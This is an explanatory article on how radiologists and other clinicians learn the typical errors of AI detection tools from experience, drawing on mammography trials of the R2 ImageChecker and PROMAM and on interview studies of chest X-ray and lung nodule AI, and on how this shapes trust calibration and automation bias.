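# How users learn an AI system's typical errors from experience, and how this shapes their trust in it

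## What an informal model of an AI system is

People who use an AI system in their daily work learn where it tends to go wrong, and they act on that knowledge. Most of it stays unwritten. It matters a good deal in medicine, where clinicians now use software to read images, draft notes and support decisions. According to *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026), the central question is when, and under what conditions, clinicians can trust such a system. The best-documented early case comes from breast screening, where radiologists read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with software that marks suspicious areas. Researchers call these marks prompts, a term unrelated here to the instructions people type into a language model.

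Suppose a radiologist sees that an AI tool has marked a spot near the border of an image, remarks that it always does that there, and moves on. By comparing the tool's marks with her own reading of the same images, case by case, she has learned that it often marks this region and that she found nothing wrong there when she looked. She has not counted, so she does not know in what share of images this happens. She also does not know why the tool does it, or whether it will still do so after its next update. If a cancer ever lay under a mark she dismissed, she may not have heard of it. Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022), in *Holding AI to Account*, quote a radiologist who made a similar remark about marks along the edge of the film, and they call what readers build up in this way a "system biography".

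An informal model of an AI system is the set of unwritten beliefs a user holds about what the system does well, what it gets wrong and when. These beliefs, which may be false, may concern a place in the image, a type of finding, a group of patients or a direction of error, such as a tendency to mark too much.

Users can form such beliefs because software errors recur. *Rethinking AI in Medical Imaging* (2026) counts this among the faults of current imaging systems, because a standard model cannot carry a correction over to later cases and so repeats the same mistake. This is a nuisance for the user who has to keep correcting it, but it also lets her learn which errors to expect. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses "error boundary" for the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong, and argues that a person who is aware of it can decide when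 to accept a recommendation and when to override it.

### Mental models and folk theories

Psychologists have an older and broader term, "mental model", for a person's internal picture of how something works. According to Anderson, Howe and Tolmie, the term came into wider use in 1983, when two influential books appeared under that title, one by Johnson-Laird and one edited by Gentner and Stevens. That year, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman distinguished mental models from conceptual models. The Interaction Design Foundation's *Mental models* explains that he used "conceptual model" to mean a device for teaching or understanding a system. A vendor's training slides would be an example. A mental model is what the user actually has in mind, and Norman thought these were usually incomplete and unstable, with users forgetting details and confusing one device with another.

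The term "folk theory" comes from anthropology and psychology, where it means lay people's explanation of how something works. In 1986, the anthropologist Willett Kempton applied the idea to home heating. Some householders believed the thermostat worked like a valve, so they turned it well past the temperature they wanted because they thought this would warm the house faster.

An informal model overlaps with both but can contain less than either. The radiologist can believe that the tool marks the border too often without any theory of what happens inside it. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) distinguishes an AI agent's model of its own task and abilities, $M^R$, from the human's belief about that model, $M^R_h$. Where the two differ, the human may find the agent's behaviour surprising or incomprehensible. A detection aid has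 no model of its own abilities, so the nearest thing to $M^R$ is the program itself. The informal model corresponds to $M^R_h$.

### What a validation study measures

Developers and hospitals instead learn about a system's errors through formal validation. They test the system, or clinicians using it, on cases whose true state they already know, and they report averages. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are diseased.

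*The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) describes a British trial with a test set of 60 cancers and 120 normal cases, a prevalence of one in three. The table below shows an imaginary system's results on a set with the same make-up and on 1,000 women at a screening clinic, assuming eight of them have cancer.

| Cases | Total | Flagged | Not flagged | Result |
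|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, cancer | 60 | 45 | 15 | Sensitivity 75% |
| Test set, normal | 120 | 18 | 102 | Specificity 85% |
| Clinic, cancer | 8 | 6 | 2 | Sensitivity 75% |
| Clinic, normal | 992 | 149 | 843 | Specificity 85% |

The system has the same sensitivity and specificity in both settings, but its flags are correct far less often in the clinic. In the test set, 45 of the 63 flags (71 per cent) fall on a cancer, compared with 6 of 155 (about 4 per cent) in the clinic. A radiologist at the clinic could fairly say that the system is nearly always wrong when it flags something, while the developer could also fairly quote a specificity of 85 per cent. This matters when comparing the two kinds of knowledge, because trials commonly use test sets with far more disease than is found in a clinic. Alberdi and colleagues describe this as a standard criticism of such trials, and cite evidence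 that radiologists themselves behave differently when prevalence changes.

Averages also hide differences between kinds of case. Suppose half of the 60 cancers in the table show up as calcifications (tiny deposits of calcium) and half as masses. The system would have a sensitivity of 75 per cent if it found 29 of the 30 calcifications and 16 of the 30 masses. A radiologist who had noticed the weakness with masses would know something useful that the single figure leaves out. *Computer Aided Detection*, a later handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, adds that even the average failure rates of both reader and tool can mislead. How often the tool fails on the cases that the reader would also get wrong without it matters more.

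Average performance figures convey little of what a user's informal model of an AI system contains. *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on screening mammography* reports that film readers' average sensitivity was 0.78 without prompts and 0.81 with them, and their specificity was 0.86 without prompts and 0.87 with them. Neither difference was statistically significant. A hospital can use these figures to decide whether the tool is worth buying, but a radiologist can't use them to judge a single prompt at the border of an image.

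Validation can measure a system's performance on subgroups of cases as well as its average performance. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) uses the term "behavior descriptions" for details of how a system performs on such subgroups. Developers can pass these descriptions on to users. Their content is similar to that of an informal model, but they are based on different evidence. A developer who tests a subgroup knows the right answer for each case and can count the errors, while a user works from memory and often never learns the right answer.

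### Explanations and knowledge of the software

Some systems provide explanations of their output. A local explanation covers one case. For example, a saliency map highlights the regions of an image that contributed most to a prediction. A global explanation covers the system's overall behaviour. Developers design both kinds, whereas the user has to build an informal model herself. Explanations may change that model, and Zahedi and colleagues treat them as one way to bring a person's beliefs closer to how the system actually works.

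Procter and colleagues studied a mammography aid that gave no explanations, so its users had to find their own. The researchers liken the resulting biography to a global account, because it describes the tool in general. The radiologist still had to work out why a particular prompt had appeared on a particular image, and to justify ignoring it.

The radiologist was better equipped to explain the mammogram than to explain the software's prompt. Radiologists know how X-rays form an image and how breast tissue is arranged, which helps them tell a speck of dust on the film from a calcification. They had no comparable knowledge of the software, so Procter and colleagues expected the radiologists' biography of it to be partial and inaccurate.

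In *Trust in automation*, a widely used 2004 review, Lee and See name three kinds of information on which people base their trust in an automated system: its performance (what it does), its process (how it operates) and its purpose (why its designers built it). An informal model consists mostly of performance information, but people also use performance to infer process. For example, a radiologist who sees many marks at the border might conclude that the program mistakes the film edge for the edge of a mass. Even if she were wrong, she could still predict the next mark correctly, and her theory would mislead her only when she applied it to a new kind of image. Lee and See also report, from research on trust between people, that trust with a single basis can be volatile.

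*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), which reports a study with clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics, argues that clinicians do not necessarily need mathematical transparency from an AI system. It cites researchers who favour cross-checking, in which the clinician compares the AI output with the patient's history and treats it as one signal among many. Clinicians don't have time to cross-check everything equally, and knowing the system's usual errors helps them decide what to check most closely.

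### Trust and reliance

Trust here means a user's expectation that the system will be right, either in general or for a particular kind of case. Lee and See define it somewhat more broadly, as the attitude that the system will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is what the user then does with the output, whether she accepts, checks, corrects or ignores it.

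Lee and See treat trust as an attitude in a sequence they take from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The radiologist believes that border prompts are harmless, so she has little trust in them, intends to pass over them, and usually does. But workload, confidence in her own skill and lack of time also affect what she does. A tired reader with a long queue may accept output that she does not much trust, and a reader who trusts the tool completely may still check its output because the screening programme requires it. Recording only how often clinicians accept a system's output therefore does not measure their trust.

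How well trust fits the system is a separate matter, and Lee and See describe the fit by three properties.

**Calibration**, in Lee and See's sense, is the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's capability. If a detection aid finds about nine cancers in ten at a given clinic, a radiologist who expects it to find practically all of them overtrusts it, and one who expects it to find half distrusts it. Overtrust can lead to misuse, where people rely on a system when they should not, and distrust to disuse, where they reject help they could have used. In Lee and See's example of misplaced trust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) defines trust as calibrated when people's judgements, and ideally their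 reliance too, track the system's actual capability under the conditions they experience. Engineers also speak of calibrating an instrument, and *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* requires this of clinical AI before it enters practice, but this kind of calibration checks the machine rather than the person's expectation.

**Resolution** is how much a user's trust changes as a system's capability changes. If a radiologist works at two hospitals, and the AI aid at one finds 95 cancers in 100 while the aid at the other finds 60, but she is almost equally confident in both, her trust has poor resolution.

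**Specificity** is how much a person's trust depends on the particular part of the system or the particular time. A radiologist shows functional specificity if she trusts the aid's prompts for calcifications but doubts its prompts for masses. She shows temporal specificity if she trusts it less on the morning when a technician has just installed a new X-ray machine, then adjusts her trust again as the images stabilize. Specificity has a separate meaning as a diagnostic measure, where it is the share of healthy cases that a system does not flag.

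Trust can be well calibrated overall and still have poor specificity. A radiologist who expected the imaginary system in the table to find three in four cancers would be right on average. But she would trust it too little on calcifications, where it finds 29 of 30, and too much on masses, where it finds 16 of 30.

To do better, she needs experience of particular cases and some way of learning whether the system was right about them. She forms a rule from a run of similar cases, for example that prompts at the border are harmless. She then trusts those prompts less and spends less time on them. She may pass the rule on to a colleague, who starts to skip the same prompts without having seen the cases behind it. If the hospital changes its equipment or the vendor updates the software, the rule may need revision, and one of them will need to recheck marks that both have learned to ignore.

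## How mammogram readers learned the habits of a detection aid

Around the year 2000, British researchers studied how film readers worked with detection aids for mammograms. A film reader examines a woman's mammogram and decides whether to recall her for further tests. Most film readers are radiologists, but some are breast clinicians or radiographers, the staff who take the X-rays. The main tool in these studies was the R2 ImageChecker, made by the Californian company R2 Technology. Its error rates are now out of date, but the researchers also recorded what readers came to believe about its errors and how their decisions changed.

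The ImageChecker analysed a digitised mammogram and placed prompts on features that might be cancer. Its designers meant the prompts only to draw the reader's attention to features she might have overlooked, which she would then judge for herself. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) cites an earlier evaluation that found the tool's sensitivity to be up to 90 per cent. This sensitivity came with many false prompts. In one study the tool placed an average of 2.06 prompts on each case, which was normally four images, two of each breast.

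At a screening clinic, almost all of those prompts would be false. *Human Factors in Computer-aided Mammography* (Hartswood, 1999) gives British detection rates of 6.3 cancers per thousand women at a first screening visit and 3.4 at later visits. If the average of 2.06 prompts per woman held, there would be about 2,060 prompts and about six cancers for every thousand women on their first visit. Even if the tool marked every cancer in both views of the breast, fewer than one prompt in a hundred would be correct.

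### Learning to expect a prompt

Ethnographers spent about a month in total watching readers use the ImageChecker, partly in trial sessions and partly in everyday screening. They filmed the readers, asked them to think aloud, and later reviewed the cases the readers had found difficult.

Readers cared a good deal about what a prompt meant. Sometimes they had no idea why the tool had marked a feature. At other times they identified it as a composite shadow, where layers of normal tissue overlap, and explained why the software might have mistaken it for a mass. In *'Repairing' the Machine*, Hartswood, Procter and colleagues (2003) used observations made during the clinical trial to argue that such trials overlook the social and collaborative side of medical work. Procter and colleagues quote that paper's description of how the reader has to "repair" what the machine shows by working out whether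 a marked feature is significant.

Over time, readers came to expect particular prompts. They would say they had known the tool would mark a certain feature, and they sometimes dismissed the prompt because they had already judged the feature benign. One reader said of a mark that seemed to be an artefact (a flaw in the image, not in the breast) that "it's often along the edge of the film". Another passed over a row of prompts because they were all on "innocent things". According to Alberdi and colleagues, readers did not necessarily ignore a prompt they expected, but their knowledge of the tool affected how they interpreted it.

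Before the trial, the organisers told all the readers how often to expect prompts and showed them examples of cases where the tool often marked the wrong thing. So the readers' informal model probably combined what they had noticed while using the tool with what the organisers had taught them.

Hartswood's thesis shows in more detail how such beliefs form. It concerns an older system, PROMAM, which Edinburgh University and the Royal Observatory at Edinburgh developed. PROMAM used one program to find tiny calcifications and another to find masses with blurred borders. Three film readers thought aloud as they worked through prompted cases in two sessions. They knew little about how the programs worked, although two had marked up films for the developers.

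One of these readers noticed that the program for masses tended to mark streaks of fibrous tissue. After seeing this in several cases, she called a later prompt "our friend". She was right, and the other two readers missed the pattern. She also worked out that the calcification program responded to specks that were close together. She was right again, but the program then marked an area where she could see no cluster, and she could not explain why. Hartswood suggests that it may have misclassified small bright spots, such as places where lines of tissue cross, as extra specks of calcium. A reader who did not know this could happen could not reconcile the exception with her rule.

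The readers also wrongly concluded that PROMAM looked for asymmetry between the breasts, which can be a sign of cancer. Its program for masses often marked dense patches of normal tissue by mistake, and because breasts are naturally asymmetric, such a patch often had no counterpart on the other side. One reader praised the system as "quite good at detecting asymmetry" and wondered if it was too sensitive. He was surprised when it left a striking asymmetry unmarked. When it marked a case with no real asymmetry, he kept his rule by suggesting that the two films had received different exposures. He began to suspect that the program was looking for masses only towards the end of the second session, after several cases with prompts on both breasts.

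A wrong belief of this sort could affect a patient. In one case, a very large prompt led a reader to re-examine the left breast, where she thought she saw a faint distortion of the tissue, and she decided to recall the woman. She had assumed that there was a good medical reason for the prompt and took the distortion to be that reason. But PROMAM could not detect distortion, and had marked the whole region as a possible mass.

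Hartswood called such a set of beliefs a biography in 1999. Procter and colleagues later took the term from a 2010 paper by Slack and colleagues on the ImageChecker, and proposed that readers share and annotate such a biography. The PROMAM sessions suggest that its contents can differ between readers and include mistakes. After seeing the same cases as her colleagues, one reader had a correct rule about fibrous streaks that they lacked, and a mistaken rule about asymmetry had lasted for most of two sessions.

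### A trial with no average effect

The clinical trial of the ImageChecker tested whether prompts improved readers' decisions. The 50 readers were 30 consultant radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians. They read 180 cases twice, once with prompts and once without, at least a week apart and in random order. The cases included 60 cancers, 40 of which had been detected at screening. The other 20 were interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, and a panel of radiologists had judged that the original readers had missed them. The organisers asked the readers to examine each film in the normal way before looking at the prompts, which were printed on paper.

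The prompts made no significant difference to average sensitivity or specificity, although there was room for improvement. Without prompts, the readers made 2,994 decisions about cancers and got 741 of them wrong, or 24.7 per cent. In 314 of those errors, the tool had marked the cancer correctly. Alberdi and colleagues calculated that if readers had acted on every correct prompt and made no new mistakes, their error rate would have fallen to 14.3 per cent. Their actual error rate with prompts was 24.2 per cent.

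To test whether readers had stopped paying attention to a tool that marked so much, Alberdi and colleagues looked at the decisions that readers changed between the two readings. A decision became better if the reader was wrong without prompts and right with them, and worse if the reverse happened. The table groups these changes by what the tool had done.

| Case and tool output | Worse with prompts | Better with prompts | Odds of a worse decision |
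|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 113 | 147 | 0.77 |
| Cancer, not marked in the right place | 89 | 73 | 1.22 |
| Normal, no prompt | 42 | 103 | 0.41 |
| Normal, at least one prompt | 495 | 443 | 1.12 |

A changed decision was more likely to be an improvement when the tool marked a cancer correctly, and more likely to be a mistake when it did not. The odds of a worse decision (the number of worse decisions divided by the number of better ones) were 1.58 times as high when the tool failed to mark the cancer correctly. The difference was larger for normal cases, with a ratio of 2.74.

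These effects nearly cancel out in the totals, so an analyst who saw only the averages would conclude that the tool had no effect. For cancers, 202 decisions became worse and 220 became better. For normal cases, 537 became worse and 546 became better.

Readers also change their minds when they read the same film twice without help, so many of these changes must be noise. But noise should produce about as many better decisions as worse ones, whatever the tool had done. A more serious weakness is that the counts treat every decision as independent, although only about 15 cancers lacked a correct prompt and the same 50 readers judged all of them. Alberdi and colleagues therefore also compared cases instead of single decisions. The effect of correct output remained clear for normal cases (p = 0.003) but was only just significant for cancers (p = 0.045).

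The tool also tended to miss the same cancers as the readers. When reading without prompts, readers missed 57 per cent of the cancers that the tool had failed to mark correctly, compared with 14 per cent of those it had marked correctly. The tool was therefore least useful on the films where readers most needed help, which limits what the two can achieve together. The link was much weaker for normal cases, where readers working without prompts wrongly recalled 19 per cent of the cases the tool had marked and 16 per cent of those it had not. Cancers that most readers could already detect tended to become easier to detect with the tool, while those that more than about 60 per cent of readers missed became harder.

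Readers with prompts still passed a correctly marked cancer as normal 279 times. They were used to dismissing prompts as noise or obviously benign tissue, and some of the prompts they dismissed this way were on cancers. PROMAM often marked harmless calcium in the arteries, and one reader who used it had already admitted that a long run of such prompts might make her less careful about checking that each one really lay on an artery.

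### When the tool left a cancer unmarked

Readers' error rate showed a statistically significant change in only one group of cases in the trial, the normal cases without any prompts. Readers wrongly recalled these 15.5 per cent of the time without the tool and 9.7 per cent of the time with it. Prompts cannot have caused this drop directly, because these cases had none, but readers seem to have taken the absence of prompts as a sign that a film was normal.

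The trial had too few unmarked cancers to show whether the same lesson could do harm. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes a follow-up with 60 new cases. Thirty were cancers, and the tool had missed 20 of them. It had placed prompts only in the wrong place on 11 and no prompts on the other nine. The researchers kept the set as similar as they could to the earlier ones and did not tell readers that the tool would perform worse. Twenty readers from the trial read the cases with the tool's output.

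These readers recalled only 52 per cent of the cancers, whereas readers with prompts in the trial had averaged 76 per cent. To check whether the new cases were simply hard, the researchers gave the same films to 19 other readers without the tool's output. They also asked six of the more experienced readers in this second group to look at the cancers again, knowing where each one was. On this evidence, the researchers judged that six cancers were probably occult (not visible on a mammogram) and excluded them. The table shows the share of the remaining 24 that each group recalled.

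| Tool output | Cancers | Readers with the tool | Readers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked in the right place | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 9 | 55% | 67% |
| No prompt | 5 | 33% | 54% |
| All | 24 | 61% | 73% |

The overall difference was statistically significant, as were the differences for the two kinds of cancer that the tool missed. The gap was widest where there was no prompt at all. The readers with the tool also falsely recalled fewer unmarked normal cases, 6 per cent compared with 12 per cent.

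Alberdi and colleagues proposed that readers had learned from experience that an unmarked film was usually normal, and that they took the lack of prompts as reassurance. They might have learned this from the earlier test sets, where the tool left about one in five normal cases unmarked but fewer than one in ten cancers. Unmarked films were thus more than twice as common among normal cases as among cancers. Prompts appeared on about four in five normal cases and more than nine in ten cancers, so the presence of a prompt was only weak evidence of cancer. It was therefore sensible for readers to give more weight to unmarked films than to marked ones.

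A case that the tool left unmarked was more likely to be a cancer in the follow-up than in the trial. Each of the trial's three sets had contained six to eleven unmarked normal cases and only one or two unmarked cancers. The follow-up set had 18 unmarked normal cases and nine unmarked cancers, so a third of its unmarked cases were cancers. Only ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire afterwards, but four of those ten had not noticed the change and thought that the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found its prompts more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting.

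Readers' remarks support the idea that the absence of a prompt reassured them. The ethnographers saw some readers treat it as evidence against a recall. One reader using PROMAM, who had seen an asymmetry that the system had not marked, spoke of the "comfort factor" of thinking that it had "seen it and dismissed it". Hartswood points out that the reader had no grounds for this comfort, because PROMAM was not built to assess asymmetries, might not have picked the feature out for analysis, and sometimes missed cancers.

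A rival explanation is that readers may have looked more briefly at films the aid had left unmarked and never seen the cancer. Earlier laboratory experiments, mostly with students, had found automation bias, a tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, and had traced some of the resulting errors to reduced attention. Under the first explanation, readers noticed something doubtful but dismissed it. The remedies would differ, since better search habits would not help a reader who had already found the abnormality.

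In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues thought it likely that reduced attention had played a part in at least some instances. The following year, they called it plausible but said they had found no evidence of it in the trial or the follow-up. The procedure somewhat favours the other explanation, reassurance. Readers were supposed to study the films before turning to the printout, and anyone who did so would have finished her search before she knew that the tool had marked nothing. In the trial, readers could choose "recall", "no recall" or one of two less certain answers in between. When they had been unsure about a normal case without the tool, they tended to move towards "no recall" when they read it with the tool, which also suggests reassurance. But a reader who looked less carefully would find less to worry about too. Recall decisions cannot show which explanation is right, although a record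 of readers' eye movements might.

The comparison between the two groups has weaknesses. The researchers planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first, so they could not assign readers to groups at random. Twelve of the 20 readers with the tool were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. The readers with the tool also recalled fewer cases of every kind, including cancers with a correct prompt, though that difference was not significant. If they were more reluctant to recall women in general, this could explain part of the gap. It would not readily explain why the gap was more than twice as wide for unmarked cancers as for correctly marked ones, but only five unmarked cancers remained in the analysis.

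Conditions in both the trial and the follow-up differed from those in a clinic. The high share of cancers may have changed how readers behaved, although it cannot explain the difference between two groups who saw the same films. The readers also worked alone, whereas in the British programme two people commonly read each film, often discuss the difficult ones, and can consult earlier mammograms and medical records. Clinic readers also have much longer to get to know a tool. The extra time could correct a mistaken belief or entrench it, since nearly every unmarked film in a clinic is normal and a reader may wait a long time for a counterexample. Alberdi and colleagues suggested mixing invented cases with wrong output into the normal workload, so that readers keep such errors in mind.

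The follow-up is therefore good evidence that a blank film can mislead experienced readers, but weak evidence of how often this happened in practice. The evidence that readers took blank films as reassurance is stronger, because it comes from the trial, the follow-up and the ethnography.

### What became of the tool, and the AI that followed

Procter and colleagues write that the system they studied failed to bring improvements in real-world settings and "was never adopted". They cite the 2005 paper by Alberdi and colleagues, which reports no decision about adoption. That paper describes observations of the tool in everyday screening practice, so some British readers were using it outside the trial. It also mentions that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the ImageChecker in June 1998, which opened the American market to the manufacturer. Procter and colleagues call the system a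 prototype, which does not fit a product with that approval. Approval alone does not show how many American clinics bought the tool, but "never adopted" can apply at most to the British screening programme.

Screening services have since turned to AI based on deep learning, which can give an examination a risk score as well as mark regions of the image. There is less evidence about how breast radiologists judge these systems than there is for the older detection aids. Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2024), in *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, surveyed Swedish breast radiologists in late 2021. Of about 105 in the country, 47 replied, and 25 of those (53 per cent) said they would trust AI assessments to a high or somewhat high degree. Many wanted more information to help them decide how far to trust the AI. The survey did not define "trust" and asked about AI in general,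 so the answers reflect expectations more than experience with one system's errors.

Högberg and colleagues also point out that some clinics may show the AI's marks and scores to the radiologist as she reads, while others may hide them to keep her judgement independent. A radiologist who sees the output next to her own reading can build up a biography of the system, as the ImageChecker's readers did, but she can't do so if the output is always hidden.

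Danish screening has given AI a more independent role. Jensen and Bjerring (2026) report in *Between Theoretical and Empirical Ethics of Healthcare Artificial Intelligence* that it increasingly acts as the first of two readers. Its assessment carries the same weight as a radiologist's, and the human second reader cannot overrule it alone. The paper argues that clinical practice accepts this arrangement as ethical, partly because radiologists are scarce and there are many films to read. It draws on policy and press documents rather than interviews, so it is better evidence of official acceptance than of what radiologists think about the system's errors. Radiologists' knowledge of those errors has less direct effect under this arrangement. A reader who recognised one of the ImageChecker's usual false prompts could dismiss it, but a Danish radiologist who recognises one of the AI's usual false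 alarms needs someone else's agreement to set it aside.

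## How single cases become a rule about the system

A radiologist who recognises a system's usual false alarms probably began with one odd mark. Getting from that mark to a rule takes about six steps: an output surprises her, she judges it wrong, finds a reason for it, groups it with earlier cases, predicts the next one, and then keeps or drops the rule. Users may skip steps or take them in a different order. The PROMAM reader, for example, learned to predict marks on fibrous tissue correctly while knowing little about how the program worked.

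For newer systems, most of the evidence on these steps comes from interviews with clinicians who use AI to read chest images. *Early experiences of integrating an artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support system* (Farič, Hinder and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 39 people, including 11 consultant radiologists, about Veye Lung Nodules, a tool that finds and measures nodules, small spots in the lung that may be early cancers, on CT scans. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 20 doctors at a public clinic in Singapore, where Lunit INSIGHT CXR sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues, 2026) is based on visits to five departments that were using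 AI for the first time, in a trial of a tool that moved suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue.

These researchers interviewed clinicians about what they believed and did, but did not track any one rule from its first case to its last or check the clinicians' beliefs against a count of the tool's errors. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how clinicians reason about a system than of whether their rules are true.

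### From a surprise to a rule

An output can surprise a user only if she expected something else. A false prompt easily surprises her because it marks a place where she sees nothing wrong. A missed abnormality has no mark, so the miss surprises her only if she has already found the abnormality herself. Even if the two errors were equally common, users would therefore have more false prompts than misses to learn from.

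Some surprises are also more memorable than others. A doctor in Singapore recalled hearing that the AI had picked up a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and that the patient then received care. The story is fair evidence that the tool can find a pneumothorax, but it doesn't show how many the tool misses, and a miss that nobody noticed could not become a story. Accounts like this one influence clinicians. *From resistance to reliance* (Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten of the 18 radiologists interviewed in Amsterdam and Zurich said colleagues' opinions influenced their trust in AI, particularly when a respected peer had had a good experience.

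To judge an output wrong, a user must compare it with something, usually her own reading. The Singapore doctors gained confidence in the tool when its output matched their own interpretation or the radiologist's report. One called it "largely credible" because it agreed with what he and his colleagues expected. *Health Care Professionals’ Experience of Using AI* (Ayorinde, Mensah and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 25 studies of clinicians who used machine-learning tools at work and found that some clinicians thought the AI merely confirmed their own judgement.

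Agreement with the user's own reading is a reasonable test of the system only when that reading is right. Some of the Singapore doctors doubted their skill with X-rays and preferred to wait for the radiologist. A more confident user may misjudge a case without knowing it, then base their rule about the system partly on that mistake. Readers in the ImageChecker trial who dismissed a correct mark on a cancer had reason to remember it as another false prompt.

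Even so, users can get the direction of a system's errors right. The Singapore doctors said that the tool overcalled, or flagged too much, and the clinic had set it up to do so. To reduce misses, the researchers had lowered the score at which it flagged a film from 0.15 to 0.10, which gave a sensitivity of 93.2 per cent and a specificity of only 71.7 per cent in validation. Over ten weeks in 2025, the tool flagged 410 of 587 films, or 70 per cent. If the validation figures held in the clinic, about 64 per cent of the films were truly abnormal. That seems high for primary care, where, as Kuang and colleagues note, many films show nothing of clinical importance. Either the tool overcalled even more than its validation predicted, or many patients had minor abnormalities such as old scars.

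*Navigating the Spectrum* (2024) similarly reports that chest X-ray AI alone produced 1.7 times as many positive findings as radiologists who had its help. The extra findings are false positives only if the radiologists were right.

The English staff also worried about overcalling, but it is less clear that they learned this from cases. The consultant radiographer whom Stavropoulou and colleagues quote on this said CT referrals might go up, and a user can believe that before seeing any false alarms.

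Once users have judged an output wrong, they often look for a reason. Radiologists and radiographers in the English departments pointed out that the tool analysed only the X-ray, whereas they also considered the patient's age, symptoms and earlier films. A Singapore doctor gave a more specific reason: if a patient's pneumonia is clearing up, the AI will still highlight the shadow, because it does not compare the new film with the old one. Knowing this, users can expect the tool to flag the same patient again at the next visit and to keep flagging old scars. *Navigating the Spectrum* gives another such reason: most chest X-ray tools analyse only the frontal image, while a radiologist can settle a doubtful case by also looking at the side view.

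Both of these reasons concern what goes into the system, and a user can confirm them by asking the vendor. A theory about what happens inside the program is much harder for her to check. The PROMAM readers' mistaken belief about asymmetry lasted because it fitted many of the marks they saw. Users want such theories, and one who badly wants a reason may settle for the first that fits. Half of the radiologists in the study by Chupetlovska and colleagues raised transparency as a condition of trust, which for them included knowing what might make the program malfunction. One compared this with knowing the basic physics of an MRI scanner, without which a radiologist can say only that it sometimes works and sometimes doesn't.

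The user then has to decide which earlier cases belong with the new one. The radiologists who used Veye Lung Nodules grouped its errors by anatomy. It sometimes circled a blood vessel or a pleural plaque (a harmless thickened patch on the lining of the lung) as if it were a nodule. It could also miss masses, even large ones, where the blood vessels meet the central part of the chest, and it did poorly on growths inside the main airways.

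The errors a user expects in future depend on how the user groups the past ones. Suppose a radiologist remembers five false marks, all on blood vessels close to the heart in elderly patients scanned on the same machine. She could blame the vessels, the location, the patients' age or the scanner. To tell which is right, she would need cases in which these features don't all occur together, such as a vessel far from the heart in a young patient. If she has already settled on vessels, she may not notice that the marks stop when the hospital uses its other scanner.

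The company that developed Veye Lung Nodules may have taught radiologists some of these groups. It trained the staff and answered their queries, and Farič and colleagues describe its support as unusually generous. The interviews do not separate what the company told radiologists from what they learned through cases.

The last two steps, prediction and revision, depend on what the rule makes the user do. A rule about where a system misses things tends to produce new evidence, because users check those places themselves. A radiologist who knew about the blind spots near the central vessels said that this led people to review those areas very carefully, and they learn a little more each time about whether the tool really fails there. A rule about false alarms tends to cut the evidence off, because users stop checking what the system marks. Another radiologist said of the marks on vessels and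 plaques that "we would just ignore that". This saves time, but if one of the ignored marks lay on a real nodule, nobody would be looking for it.

A general belief that the system is good can also keep users from seeing evidence of its errors. One consultant was confident that Veye Lung Nodules picked up practically everything that looked like a nodule, and no longer made very detailed checks. When a mark seemed unconvincing, this consultant went back to the images without the AI's marks. This routine will expose false alarms but rarely missed nodules, because the consultant looks again only in response to a mark. A radiologist at another hospital first read the lungs in the usual way, then opened the AI's results and looked again at anything she had not already found. This takes longer, but it lets her form her own judgement before comparing it with the tool's.

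Radiographers in the English departments tended to go along with a flag even when they suspected it was false, because they would answer for the consequences of dismissing a correct one. This caution leads to extra CT scans for patients who may not need them, but it may also help radiographers learn when flags are false. A scan shows whether the flag was right, so a radiographer who hears the result can check her suspicion, which she could not do if she had dismissed the flag.

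### Where feedback comes from and what it leaves out

A patient in one of Stavropoulou and colleagues' focus groups asked how anyone will know when the AI makes a mistake. A clinician might find out in four main ways, each of which misses some cases.

| Source of feedback | When it usually arrives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own reading | At once | Abnormalities that she and the system both miss; correct marks that she dismisses |
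| A colleague's reading or report | Within minutes or a day | Abnormalities that both people miss; errors that both take over from the system |
| A further scan or a biopsy | Days or weeks later | Every patient whom nobody referred |
| Follow-up, including cancers that appear later | Months or years later | Patients who move away; cases that nobody traces back to the old image |

A radiologist learns about an AI tool's errors most quickly and most often from her own reading of the scans, but that reading has large gaps. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* (2024) cites a study in which radiologists missed 15 per cent of lung cancers on screening CT scans. Half of the missed cancers were visible but the radiologist did not detect them, another 35 per cent were not visible on the scan, and in the remaining 15 per cent the radiologist saw something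 but did not diagnose it as cancer. So for every 1,000 lung cancers, radiologists failed to detect 75 that were visible. If an AI tool missed the same 75, a radiologist could not learn of its errors from her own reading.

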